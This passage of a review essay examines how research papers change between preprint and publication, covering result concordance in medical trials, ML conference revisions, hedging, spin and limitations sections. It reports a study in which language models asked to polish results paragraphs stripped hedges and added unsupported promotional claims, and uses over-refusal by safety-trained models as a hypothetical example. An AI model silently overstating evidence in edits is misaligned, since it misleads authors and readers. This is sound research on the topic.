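| Sommer and colleagues | Disease prevention, 2020 | 161 | A different estimate for the primary outcome | 17% | 3% |
| Janda and colleagues | Clinical studies, September 2020 | 547 | Any difference in the numbers for the primary end point | 19% | 4% |
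| Bai and colleagues | Covid-19 trials, 2021 | 119 | Any difference in the numbers for the primary outcome, except rounding | 28% | 2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Clinical studies in high-impact journals, 2019–2020 | 47 | Any difference in the numbers for the primary end point | 32% | 2% |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | Covid-19 treatment and prevention, to August 2020 | 66 | A different estimate or significance for any outcome | 38% | 29%, including added or removed uncertainty |
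| Sterian and colleagues | Mpox, May–August 2022 | 60 | Any different number | 53% | 5% reversed |
| Malički and colleagues | Epidemiology, before 2020 | 121 | Any result added or removed | 68% | 10% |

How TallyBench's rise from 71% to 74%, a relative increase of about 4%, is classified depends heavily on the rule used. Janda and colleagues would have recorded a discordant result, and Sommer and colleagues a minor change. Oikonomidi and colleagues would not have called it important. Bai and colleagues would have recorded a different result but the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed only if the authors reversed their verdict on whether the treatment worked. The nearest equivalent here is whether the best model does worse than accountants, which it does in both versions.

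The number of items also matters, because a coder who checks more of them is more likely to find at least one difference. Bai and colleagues checked eight. If the eight items had changed independently, about 73% of the pairs would have differed on at least one. Only 54.6% did, so changes tend to cluster in the same papers. Nearly half of the papers differed on none, while one with a redone analysis might differ on four.

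The other explanation is urgency. When a disease is spreading, researchers post results before they have finished collecting data, and the later version then has more patients. This could partly explain why Oikonomidi and colleagues found changed results in 38% of studies while Davidson and colleagues, using the same database, found changed estimates in 8%. But the two teams also used different rules, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to timing. Janda and colleagues could test urgency more directly because they applied one rule to 293 Covid-19 pairs and 254 others. They found no significant difference between the two groups. Changes probably depend on whether researchers had finished the study when they posted it, rather than on whether it was about an emergency.

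Far fewer papers reversed their conclusions than changed their numbers, whichever rule the researchers used. These rates cover only preprints that reached a journal.

### Drafts and final papers in machine learning

Machine learning has no comparison like Janda and colleagues', but ACL Rolling Review keeps better records of drafts than most of medicine. Lu used these records to compare the drafts and camera-ready versions of EMNLP 2025 papers, with a data set of 2,054 submissions.

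Lu sorted the sections of each paper into three groups and calculated the edit distance, which runs from 0 to 1, for each group. The method and results sections changed most, with a median distance of 0.31. The median was 0.13 for each of the other two groups (introductions and conclusions, and background sections such as related work).

A distance as large as 0.31 can occur without any change to the original results. If a revision adds 450 words about new experiments to 1,000 words of methods and results, the distance is 450 ÷ 1,450, or 0.31, even though every original sentence remains. Replacing 310 of the 1,000 words gives the same distance. Lu's figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of revision.

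The amount of revision also varied widely. The mean distance was 0.40 for method and results sections, well above the median, and 0.30 for introductions and conclusions, more than double the median. Some authors must have rewritten nearly everything, while many others made light edits.

Lu also looked at which papers changed most, this time using the change in word count. The biggest changes were in papers whose first reviews averaged between 2 and 3 on the conference's scale, which is middling to low. Their authors had the most criticism to answer. There could also be a selection effect. Normally only accepted papers have a camera-ready version, so a paper with low first scores could enter this comparison only if it was accepted anyway. The low-scoring papers that were accepted may be those whose authors were willing to do the most extra work.

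The revisions seem to have improved the papers slightly. Lu had four language models score both versions, with the authors' names removed from the camera-ready version. The two larger models scored the camera-ready versions higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, gave them an average of 3.78, compared with 3.66 for the drafts. The two smaller models' scores did not differ significantly between versions. A model that only reads the text can detect a missing experiment but can't check whether the numbers in a new table are right.

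### What authors add after review

Reviewers' complaints give some idea of what goes into those revised sections. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the criticisms in reviews of 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. The most common complaints about experiments were that the baselines were weak or too few, that the authors had used too few datasets, that ablations were missing and that other people would struggle to reproduce the results. Authors can answer most of these by running something new:

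- A baseline is an existing method that authors compare their own with. Reviewers often ask for a newer or stronger one.
- An ablation is a test in which authors remove one part of their method and run it again, to see whether that part contributes anything.
- More models or datasets show whether a result holds beyond the cases that the authors first tried.
- A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much of a score is luck.

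Machine learning researchers, at least those who work with small models, can often run new experiments during the review period. Medical researchers can reanalyse old data in that time, but they can't treat another hundred patients. Machine learning papers may therefore gain more new results during review than medical papers, though nobody has compared the two directly.

Authors whose papers are near the acceptance threshold have the most to gain from extra experiments. The ICLR researchers had scores from before and after the rebuttal for more than 18,000 papers. In 2025, 23% of individual review scores went up and 1% went down. Since most papers had four reviews, this raised the average score of about half of the papers. The most common change was from 5 to 6, the two scores on either side of the borderline. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average went up, compared with 8% of those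 whose average stayed the same.

Small changes in score can alter which papers are accepted. ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, and nearly a fifth of the papers ranked in the top 30% before rebuttals fell out of it afterwards. Rank is only a rough guide to acceptance, because the organisers also weigh other things, but these changes suggest that the rebuttal matters for many papers.

Reviewers were more likely to raise their scores when authors answered with evidence, and less likely when authors defended the paper in general terms. The estimates are imprecise, and the pattern doesn't show that new experiments change reviewers' minds, because authors with stronger papers may have better evidence to offer. The initial scores and the other reviewers' opinions predicted score changes better than any rebuttal strategy did.

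The researchers measured scores but did not compare the papers themselves. A score can rise because the authors cleared up a misunderstanding without changing the experiments, or stay the same after they add a table of results. Of the 2025 papers whose average score went up, 44% were still not accepted. Their authors could submit the new experiments to another conference, where reviewers would see them as part of the original submission.

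### Whether the headline number moved

Suppose a draft's abstract reports that a new training method raises a model's score on a coding test by five points, from 76% to 81%, based on one run of each version. How that gain changes during review depends on what further work the reviewers request.

| What the authors add | Do the original scores change? | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
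| An ablation that removes one part of the method | No | Still 5 points |
| A stronger baseline, which scores 80% | No | 1 point |
| Four more seeds, which bring the averages to 76.5% and 79.5% | Yes, both | 3 points |
| Two more models, which gain 4 points and nothing | No | 5 points on the first model, 3 on average |

The ablation might need a page of new text without changing the headline number, while the stronger baseline needs only a new table row and a sentence or two but removes most of the gain. Ranking the revisions by edit distance would therefore wrongly make the ablation seem more important. Checking only whether the original scores changed would also miss the baseline's effect, because 76% and 81% appear in both versions.

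This is also why the 81.1% from medicine doesn't carry over to machine learning. In a trial, the comparison group is part of the study design and has already received placebo or usual care by the time a reviewer sees the paper. In machine learning, authors choose which methods to compare theirs with and can add another at any time. A concordance study in machine learning would therefore have to check whether the comparison methods changed, as well as the scores.

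No study seems to have tracked benchmark scores from preprint to published version across a large number of machine learning papers. Klein and colleagues compared the text of arXiv papers, not their results. Ruan and colleagues came closer by labelling edits to facts, evidence and claims in language-processing papers, but their labels don't record whether a score went up or down. Lu's comparison locates edits in the relevant sections but doesn't track how scores changed.

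The EMNLP records would be a good place to start because they include both the draft the reviewers read and the camera-ready version. Coders could take the main result from each draft, look for it in the camera-ready version, and note the score, the strongest baseline, the number of seeds and the test set. They could then classify the differences by size, as Sommer and colleagues did, and by cause, as Bai and colleagues did.

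Deciding which result is the main one would be hard. Trial researchers usually name their primary outcome in advance, and 76% of the trials that Davidson and colleagues compared had been registered before they began. A machine learning paper may have ten tables and no declared primary outcome, and its authors can change which score they put in the abstract without changing any number in the tables. Coders would need to pick the main result from the draft before they looked at the final version. Otherwise they might adopt the authors' final choice, which could be whichever number looked best.

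## Changes in how strongly conclusions are worded

Authors can change what a paper claims without changing its data. Suppose researchers find that, among 12 language models, those with more safety training refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers did not train the models, so some other difference between the models could explain the pattern. In the preprint's abstract they write, "More safety training increases refusals of harmless requests."

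Researchers could revise a sentence about 12 models without changing the models or the counts. They could add a hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", to weaken the claim, or a booster, such as "clearly" or "proves", to strengthen it. They could also change the claim itself.

| Change | Revised wording | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hedge | More safety training may increase refusals of harmless requests | Weaker |
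| Add a booster | More safety training clearly increases refusals of harmless requests | Stronger |
| Narrow the scope | In 12 language models, more safety training increased refusals of harmless requests | Narrower, but still about cause and effect |
| Swap a causal verb | Models with more safety training refuse more harmless requests | Describes a pattern and leaves the cause open |
| Add a comparison | More safety training increases refusals more than model size does | Stronger |
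| Change the title | From "Safety training makes models timid" to "Refusals of harmless requests in 12 language models" | The title no longer states a finding |

The added comparison might be true, but if the researchers had also recorded each model's age, price and developer, they chose which comparison readers would see first. Researchers can also disagree about what to call a finding, as they have over the term "emergent misalignment", which describes broad misbehaviour in a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example.

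A weaker claim isn't always more accurate. If researchers gave one model more safety training and saw refusals rise, "increases" would be fair for that model and "may increase" would understate the result. A coder judging a revision has to check each version's wording against its data.

*A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, by Chenhao Tan and Lillian Lee, collects such changes from papers on arXiv. One paper changed "studied" an algorithm to "proposed" it, which sounds like a bigger contribution. Other revisions narrowed a statement about human communication to one about mobile phones, or cut "significantly" from a claim about lower costs. Some edits are hard to classify, such as a change from "induce efficiency loss" to "are inefficient", which is more absolute but puts less emphasis on the cause.

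### Abstracts before and after journal publication

The tests that Janda and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used for changed conclusions were too coarse to pick up a new "may".

Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, studied 184 bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. They compared the abstract of each preprint's first version with the abstract of the published article. Four annotators marked every meaningful change, ignoring reformatting and rearranged text, and labelled each one by its place in the abstract, its type and its effect on the main conclusions. The types included new and deleted assertions, stronger and weaker verbs or adjectives, and changed nouns, as when "fever" becomes "high fever".

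A minor change slightly altered, softened or strengthened a main conclusion. A major change replaced it with a distinctly different one, or contradicted it.

| Largest change in the abstract | Covid-19 papers (87) | Other papers (97) |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful change | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Minor change to a main conclusion | 58.6% | 56.7% |
| Major change to a main conclusion | 17.2% | 7.2% |

Only one of the 22 major changes contradicted the preprint, while the other 21 altered a main conclusion without reversing it. The gap between the two groups comes from 15 papers in one and seven in the other, so judging a handful of papers differently would shrink it considerably.

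More than half of the abstracts had minor changes, a category that would include most rewording. Most of these changes altered the conclusion without making it stronger or weaker. Many abstracts had both strengthening and softening changes. Abstracts with a major change contained more strengthening edits than those with only minor changes, but not significantly more softening edits.

However, the data sometimes changed. In the Covid-19 abstracts, 55.3% of the annotated changes were in sentences about results, and authors often reported larger samples or new statistical tests. Some may have strengthened their conclusions because they had more patients. Brierley and colleagues did not separate these papers from ones where only the wording changed, so 7.2% and 17.2% are upper limits on the share of these abstracts with major changes caused by wording alone.

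There are other reasons for caution. The annotators discussed their labels before one of them settled the final version, and the team did not measure how often they had agreed at the start. The papers were also published unusually quickly, a median of 19 days after the preprint for Covid-19 papers and 101 days for the others, and papers that take a year may change more. Brierley and colleagues also cannot say who prompted the changes, because some authors post a preprint after a journal has already reviewed it, and journals had published the reviewers' reports for only 15 of the 184 articles.

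The study confirms that the number of edits to an abstract is a poor guide to how much its claims changed. Some abstracts with major changes had very few edits, while some heavily rearranged ones kept the same message. One of the two text-comparison tools gave significantly higher scores to major changes than to minor ones, and the other didn't.

The direction of a conclusion can help show whether authors became more cautious. Oikonomidi and colleagues classed the conclusion in each abstract as positive, neutral or negative about the Covid-19 treatment or policy. They also noted whether the authors expressed uncertainty, for example by calling for more studies or writing "might be effective".

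Oikonomidi and colleagues recorded 40 changes in conclusions, some between a preprint and its article and others between two versions of a preprint. Some studies had more than one change. The most common change, in 12 cases, was the addition of an expression of uncertainty to a positive conclusion, but in six cases a neutral conclusion became positive.

Much of this change happened on the preprint server. Of the 91 preprints with more than one version, 18 had different conclusions in the latest version than in the first. Some authors may have been responding to a journal's reviewers, and others to readers or their own new data.

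### Hedges in medical trials

Submitted manuscripts make the effect of peer review easier to study. In *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019) used software to count hedges in the discussion sections of the submitted and published versions of 446 randomised trial reports. The reports appeared in 2015 in *BMJ Open* and 27 BioMed Central journals.

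The software had a list of 190 hedges, each with a weight from 1 for a weak hedge such as "largely" to 5 for a strong one such as "may". The score was the total weight for every 100 words:

hedging score = (sum of the weights of all hedges ÷ words in the discussion) × 100

A 1,000-word discussion with ten uses of "may" and ten of "largely" would score (50 + 10) ÷ 1,000 × 100, or 6. Keserlioglu and colleagues also calculated a score that counted every hedge as 1, which would be 2 for this discussion.

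The average hedging score rose from 7.07 in the manuscripts to 7.30 in the articles. The unweighted score rose from 2.06 to 2.13, or one extra hedge in about 1,400 words. Part of this increase came from new sentences about the studies' limitations, which tend to contain hedges. Without those sentences, the unweighted score rose by 0.04.

An average change near zero can mean that authors hardly touched their hedges, or that some added them while others took them out. Keserlioglu and colleagues looked closely at the two papers with the biggest changes, whose scores went from 3.33 to 5.00 and from 6.85 to 4.30. The reviewers' reports and the authors' replies suggested that reviewers ask authors to tone some statements down and to make others less speculative. Two papers can't show how common this is, but it is a reasonable explanation for the average.

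The software also counted every hedge in the discussion, so if an author moved "may" from a comment about someone else's study to the main conclusion, the score would stay the same even though the paper's own claim had become weaker. Keserlioglu and colleagues acknowledged that it would have been better to find the sentences containing claims first and count hedges only in those.

### Spin in Covid-19 papers

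Authors can mislead readers without strong wording, for example by leaving a disappointing result out of the abstract. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. Counting hedges would not detect such omissions, so coders have to read the paper.

Bero, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-sectional study of preprints and final journal publications from COVID-19 studies*, did this for 67 studies of Covid-19 treatment or prevention, 46 of them observational. They read the first preprint and the journal article in full and looked for three kinds of spin:

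- interpretations that the study design could not support, such as a claim of cause and effect without randomisation
- recommendations that went beyond what the authors had tested, or beyond the people they had studied
- a selective focus on favourable results

Researchers found spin in 28 of the preprints (42%) and 25 of the articles (37%). It was in both versions of 23 studies, only the preprint of five, and only the article of two. So about four in five preprints with spin still had some after publication.

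One of the 23 was a small, non-randomized trial of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. In both versions, the researchers recommended giving Covid-19 patients the drug and an antibiotic "to cure their infection".

The coders knew which version was the preprint, which may have led them to find less spin in the published articles, so the true drop may be smaller than they recorded. The average gap between preprint and article was only 65 days, and Bero and colleagues suggest that hurried review may have added little. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about journals that take nine months to publish.

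### Spin in reports to a research funder

In another study, reviewers had much more success. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US funder of health research, must send every project's final report to reviewers and then post it publicly. Its editors can ask for revisions but, unlike journal editors, can't reject a report. The researchers usually also publish journal articles about the project.

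In *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), two raters read the reviewers' and editors' comments on 64 reports. Reviewers or editors had identified spin in 55 of them (86%). They most often criticised selective emphasis (46 reports), usually on statistically significant results instead of the outcomes that the researchers had planned to measure, and interpretation (40 reports). They less often criticised claims that went too far beyond the people or treatments in the study (15) and unjustified claims of cause and effect (5). Many PCORI projects are randomised trials, which can support causal claims.

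The authors addressed the comments on spin in 47 of the 55 reports, changing the text in 38 and explaining in nine why no change was necessary. The raters were fairly lenient. In one case a reviewer wanted the abstract to warn that other factors could explain the result, and the raters accepted a warning that appeared only in the discussion.

The raters checked whether authors had responded to the reviewers' comments, not whether the final report was free of spin, so they missed any spin the reviewers had missed. Mayo-Wilson, who rated some of the reports, is also an associate editor for PCORI, though at least one person from outside its review process rated each of them.

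The raters then looked for the same spin in journal articles from the same projects. The PCORI reviewers' comments were relevant to 44 articles, and 27 of these (61%) contained the spin the reviewers had identified. The rate was 63% (12 of 19) for articles that journals had accepted before PCORI sent its comments and 58% (14 of 24) for those accepted afterwards. The timing of one article was unclear.

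The researchers may have written the later articles before they received PCORI's comments, or the people who dealt with PCORI may not have passed the comments on to their co-authors. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues couldn't rule out the first explanation because they had the dates of acceptance but not of submission. But journal reviewers also read these articles, and the published versions still contained spin. Journal reviewers may have removed spin from some of the other 17 articles, which contained none, but Mayo-Wilson and colleagues couldn't check this without the submitted manuscripts.

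### Revisions on arXiv

The evidence from arXiv suggests that authors strengthen their claims more often than they weaken them. Tan and Lee compared the first and last versions of papers posted in 2011, when almost 40% of about 70,000 submissions had more than one version. They chose pairs of matched sentences from abstracts and introductions, and had nine paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge each of 500 pairs. The workers could say that the later sentence was stronger, weaker or no different in strength, or that they couldn't tell.

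At least five of the nine raters agreed on 386 sentence pairs. They judged the later sentence stronger in 194 (50%), weaker in 93 (24%) and no different in 99 (26%). This suggests that authors strengthened sentences about twice as often as they weakened them.

The judges often disagreed. Their agreement on all 500 pairs was 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges. On the 386 pairs where a majority agreed, it was 0.32.

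Tan and Lee chose members of the public as judges because the public also has to make sense of scientific claims. The judges often treated added detail as added strength, although the instructions told them not to. One paper first described its data as coming from "numerics and experiments". Its last version specified simulations of one special case and "one experimental data set". A single data set is less impressive than "experiments", but most judges called the later sentence stronger, and several said this was because it was more specific.

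In another pair, mathematicians added a condition to a theorem, so the result held in fewer cases. Most judges thought the revised version was stronger as well. One explained that the words "not totally disconnected" sounded impressive.

Authors who respond to criticism often add detail. They might change "Our method improves accuracy" to "our method improves accuracy on two of five benchmarks when the training set is small". The second claim is much narrower, but a lay judge might well call it stronger.

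If the judges mistook narrowing for strengthening in 51 of the 194 "stronger" pairs, or about one in four, the corrected counts would be 143 stronger and 144 weaker. Tan and Lee do not say how often the judges made this mistake. They also describe a few errors of other kinds, including a pair that the judges called weaker because "vectors" sounded more impressive than "images". The two-to-one ratio is therefore uncertain, though reversing it would take many errors in the same direction.

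A "stronger" label can be correct even if the authors didn't exaggerate. Judges were told to choose it if the later sentence contained more evidence, and another experiment can justify a stronger claim. The study also compared only matched sentences, so it would miss an overclaim that authors had cut or a caveat they had added in a separate sentence.

The last arXiv version is not necessarily the published one, and authors may have revised their papers for reasons other than peer review. Mathematicians made the largest number of changes, and in 2011 machine learning researchers probably contributed a small share. It would be useful to repeat the study with recent machine learning papers and judges who know the field.

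### Exaggeration in machine learning papers

Newer tools measure overstatement in machine learning papers. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and checked whether the rest of each paper supported them.

Eight language models identified each paper's own claims and selected the relevant sentences, tables and figures. They then scored each claim from 0 (fully supported by the evidence) to 1 (clearly overstated), once using only the paper and again with each reviewer's comments. James and colleagues used these scores to train smaller models to do the same job.

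They tested the method on a claim from an earlier paper by one of the team. The paper was about how training changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. They wrote several versions of the claim and gave the scoring model the same evidence each time:

- "Our observations suggest" that movement towards the origin is one of several changes: 0.1
- "We find" that the embeddings move towards the origin: 0.2
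- There is a "consistent" movement, which "clarifies" neglected regions: 0.6
- "We formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin: 0.85

The order is sensible, since the original paper contained experiments and no formal proof. But the model's scores differed from the reference scores by 0.15 on average, so it can't reliably separate a 0.1 from a 0.2. It might catch "prove" in a paper without a proof, but a single added "may" would probably change the score by less than the model's error. An average shift that small might still be detectable across thousands of papers.

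People have checked only a few of the scores. Two evaluators with doctoral-level training each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the models was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha. James and colleagues also included only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. This made the reviews more consistent but excluded papers that divided reviewers, some of which may have had the most contentious claims.

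Giving the models reviewers' comments made their scores slightly more critical, by 0.028 on average. Scores below 0.3 went up 73% of the time, and scores above 0.7 went down 79% of the time. James and colleagues see this as a sign that reviews help calibrate the models' judgements. Some of the movement probably occurs because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when anyone scores the same thing twice.

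*RIGOURATE* scores individual papers, so it doesn't show whether claims changed between versions. If some of the OpenReview files were camera-ready versions, a model might also have received a reviewer's complaint about a claim that the authors had already toned down. Researchers would learn more by using the same method to score both the draft and the camera-ready version of each paper, without telling the model which was which.

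### Language models as copy editors

Authors may also strengthen a claim by accident when they ask a language model to improve their writing. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested this with three invented paragraphs of results, each with suitable hedges and the data behind its numbers. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They then used a script to compare each revision with the original, and counted it as having drifted if it added an unsupported number, added a promotional or comparative term such as "state-of-the-art" or "outperforms", or removed a hedge.

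All 45 revisions drifted. The two models did so in different ways:

| Model | Revisions | Promotional terms added | Hedges removed | Hedges removed per revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 54 | 96 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 2 | 55 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2, the newer model, added almost no promotional language but removed hedges at least as often. An author could find a missing "may" harder to notice than an added "dramatically".

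Jha and colleagues repeated the test but told the models to use only the evidence provided. Neither model added promotional terms this time, but 28 of the 45 revisions still drifted, mostly because the models dropped hedges while rewriting sentences.

Jha and colleagues call these results preliminary. The 45 revisions came from only three paragraphs, so they are closer to three cases than to 45. The request for "compelling" text also invited overstatement. Asking only for grammar corrections or using a newer model might give a different result. The script also couldn't determine whether a missing hedge mattered. Still, authors can easily check for lost hedges by comparing their conclusions before and after editing.

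Editing with a language model could also affect comparisons between preprints and published versions. If an author uses one to polish the text just before submitting the camera-ready version, a coder might find that the claims became stronger after review and attribute this to the reviewers or the author's ambition, when the model's edits were the cause.

### Whether review restrains authors

Peer review may restrain authors, since reviewers know the field, can recommend rejection, and have little to gain from someone else's exaggeration. But competition for acceptance may also reward bold wording, because a reviewer with many papers to read may prefer a method that "solves" a problem to one that "helps somewhat on two benchmarks". Tan and Lee note that authors who overclaim may have their papers rejected, while those who understate their results may fail to show why the work is important.

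PCORI offers the best chance to tell these accounts apart, because researchers describe the same project in a report that the funder must publish and in articles that compete for space in journals. They usually changed the report when reviewers objected to spin, yet the same spin appeared in most of the relevant articles, as one would expect if competition encourages bold claims. But the report and the articles also differ in length. The report can run to 15,000 words, while a journal article may have to fit into 3,000, with less room for caveats. PCORI also trains its editors to look for spin. And its researchers still face competition, because a favourable report might help them win their next grant.

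Reviewers and editors sometimes encourage spin. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found two cases where PCORI's own review did so. In one, an editor urged the authors to interpret their results more positively, and the authors made only minimal changes. According to *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy*, an earlier study found that reviewers missed spin in nearly 80% of the papers they read, and that 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin to the abstract's conclusion.

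The modest changes in wording after review are compatible with both accounts. If reviewers ask for bolder claims about as often as more cautious ones, the average will barely change, as Keserlioglu and colleagues found for hedges. The journals in their sample also accepted about half of submissions, so authors may have had less reason to oversell than they would at a machine learning conference that rejects three-quarters.

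Competition for acceptance probably affects wording mostly before reviewers see the paper. Authors who expect a low acceptance rate can exaggerate in the abstract from the start and post the same abstract on arXiv. Both versions will then contain the exaggeration, so a study that compares them can detect what authors toned down later but will tend to miss the effects of competition.

Papers that one conference rejects and another accepts would be a better test. If authors strengthened their claims for the second conference without adding results, competition would be the likely reason. Researchers could trace some of ICLR's rejected submissions to later conferences if they could find the original drafts.

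Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML also have limited control over a paper's final wording, because they have to rely on authors' promises to tone claims down. NeurIPS limits changes to the title and abstract after acceptance, which stops authors from adding grand new claims but also keeps the final abstract close to the one that persuaded the reviewers.

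## Changes in the limitations that authors state

Authors often know about weaknesses that their papers don't mention. Keserlioglu and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Horton surveyed everyone who contributed to ten papers in the medical journal *The Lancet*. When asked directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that they had left out of their articles.

Reviewers are supposed to notice when a paper omits limitations. Keserlioglu and colleagues found almost no change in hedging in randomised trial reports, but they did find a change in how often authors acknowledged limitations.

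### Trial reports before and after review

They compared the discussion sections of the same 446 submitted manuscripts and published articles. A second program used the structure of the discussion and typical wording to find sentences in which authors acknowledged a specific limitation of their study. It had been 91.5% accurate in an earlier test.

| | Submitted manuscripts | Published articles |
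|---|---|---|
| Average number of limitation sentences | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| Papers with no limitation sentences | 202 (45%) | 147 (33%) |

The average number of sentences about limitations rose by 1.39, or 56%. Of the 202 manuscripts that stated no limitations, 63 stated at least one when published. Eight of the other 244 mentioned none in their published versions.

The increase was largest in manuscripts that started with few or no limitations. This pattern remained when Keserlioglu and colleagues grouped papers by the average of their two counts to account for regression to the mean.

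The size of the increase is less certain. After the researchers adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' likely command of English, the estimate fell to 0.62 sentences, and the margin of error included zero. The unadjusted figure still describes these papers better because it compares each article with its own manuscript.

The software counted sentences, so the count would rise if authors added detail about a limitation they had already mentioned, for example at a reviewer's request. The drop from 202 to 147 papers that stated no limitations is therefore stronger evidence than the sentence count that authors disclosed something new.

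An earlier study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* supports the finding. In 1994, Goodman and colleagues compared the quality of manuscripts before and after review and editing, and masked the comparison so that expectations wouldn't influence the ratings. Reporting of limitations was among the weakest items before review and among the most improved afterwards.

Both studies concern medical journals. The later one included only papers that were eventually published, in journals that also published their reviews. Authors may behave differently at a machine learning conference, where reviewers are anonymous and reject most papers.

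### Why authors leave limitations out

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, interviewed 20 machine learning researchers about research limitations, plus six people who knew the field but specialised in areas such as psychology or research ethics, and surveyed four more. Each of the 20 looked for limitations in a paper they had written, preferably ones the paper didn't already mention.

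Over half of the participants raised the concern that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One said that reviewers could reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and so disclosed only some of the known ones. Another usually listed only three or four. A third left out limitations that could have harmful effects on society, because other machine learning papers didn't discuss them. Several said they had played down cases where their methods might not work, because reviewers value methods that work widely.

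Page limits were another reason. One participant could have written two more pages about how poorly a dataset's results would carry over to other cultures, but thought that machine learning readers would find them a waste of time. Others didn't know which limitations to put first when they had space for only a few. Junior researchers had more trouble recognising limitations at all, and advisers had told two of them that they listed too many.

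These interviews don't show how often authors leave limitations out. Smith and colleagues recruited mostly through social media and their own networks, so the participants may have been unusually willing to discuss weaknesses.

Smith and colleagues used the interviews to develop a worksheet, also called REAL ML, which authors fill in while writing a paper. It has four steps:

1. Authors consider where limitations could have come from: constraints such as time, unforeseen problems such as failed experiments, and their own decisions.
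2. They list the limitations and classify them. The seven types are fidelity to the real problem, generalizability, robustness, reproducibility, resource requirements, tensions between values, and vulnerability to mistakes and misuse.
3. For each limitation, they write down what they could have done instead, and what reviewers, other researchers, practitioners and people affected by the work need to know.
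4. They draft a limitations section, giving priority to the limitations with the most severe effects.

TallyBench might state in step 1 that all five accountants were hired from one firm to save time. In step 2 it would list this as a limitation on generalizability. In step 3 it would add that recruiting from several firms would have taken longer, and that a company thinking of replacing its accountants should know that the human average comes from a single employer.

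Early participants did better when they started with the sources of limitations, while those who started with the types tended to fixate on the listed examples. All four survey participants said the worksheet left them better prepared to write about limitations, but nobody has compared papers written with and without it.

### Checklists and required sections

Authors may also add a limitation because a conference asks for one. NeurIPS introduced a paper checklist in 2021. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 2024 version, which has 15 questions that authors answer with "Yes", "No" or "NA" (not applicable) and a short justification.

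One question on the NeurIPS paper checklist is whether the paper discusses its limitations. Authors answer "NA" if the paper has none and "No" if it has some but doesn't discuss them. NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will look badly on a "No" to some other questions, such as whether the abstract's claims match the paper, but it gives no such warning for this one.

The guidelines encourage a separate limitations section and suggest that authors discuss strong assumptions, the number of datasets and runs, conditions in which the method works less well, how much computation it needs, and any problems with privacy or fairness. Authors may fear that admitting limitations will lead to rejection, but the guidelines say it would be worse for reviewers to find a limitation that the paper hadn't acknowledged. Reviewers will also be instructed "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations".

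The language-processing conferences ACL and EMNLP made a limitations section compulsory, starting with EMNLP in 2022. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from papers at the two conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule. The share was 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and had reached 100% by EMNLP 2025.

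Before the rule, authors could have discussed limitations elsewhere in their papers, so disclosure probably rose by less than these figures suggest. The sections are short, with a median of about 140 to 150 words since the rule took effect, but they now cover more kinds of limitation, an average of 3.02 at EMNLP 2025 compared with 1.63 at ACL 2020. The most common kind is limited scope, such as having tested only small models, which appeared in over 65% of sections by 2025.

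Thaeprasit and colleagues also studied what authors wrote after each limitation, using a language model that agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. When authors followed a limitation with something other than another limitation, it was a plan for future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the order had been random. The researchers call this a "soft landing". In 90 papers from 2025 (1.4%), the limitations section contained no explicit limitation. Some of these authors only proposed future work, without saying that the current study lacked it.

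Authors can disregard a checklist question more easily than a compulsory section. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), an analysis of the public checklists from EMNLP 2025, found that over half of authors disregarded a question about the risks and impacts of their work.

A comparison of versions can miss the effect of these rules, because authors may already have put the required section in the preprint.

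### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

Authors can also revise a paper between drafts that nobody else sees. In an experiment for NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues let authors upload a paper and its completed checklist before submitting. OpenAI's GPT-4 checked each answer against the paper and suggested improvements. Reviewers didn't see the results.

Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 papers. Of the 63 participants who completed a later survey, 70% said that GPT-4's feedback would lead them to make changes. But GPT-4 had recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 said it was too strict. Five said the advice was useful but the page limit left them no room to follow it.

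Authors mostly described changes to the checklist. Of the 35 responses that gave specifics, 14 included plans to improve justifications and six included plans to add details about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned improving the discussion of limitations.

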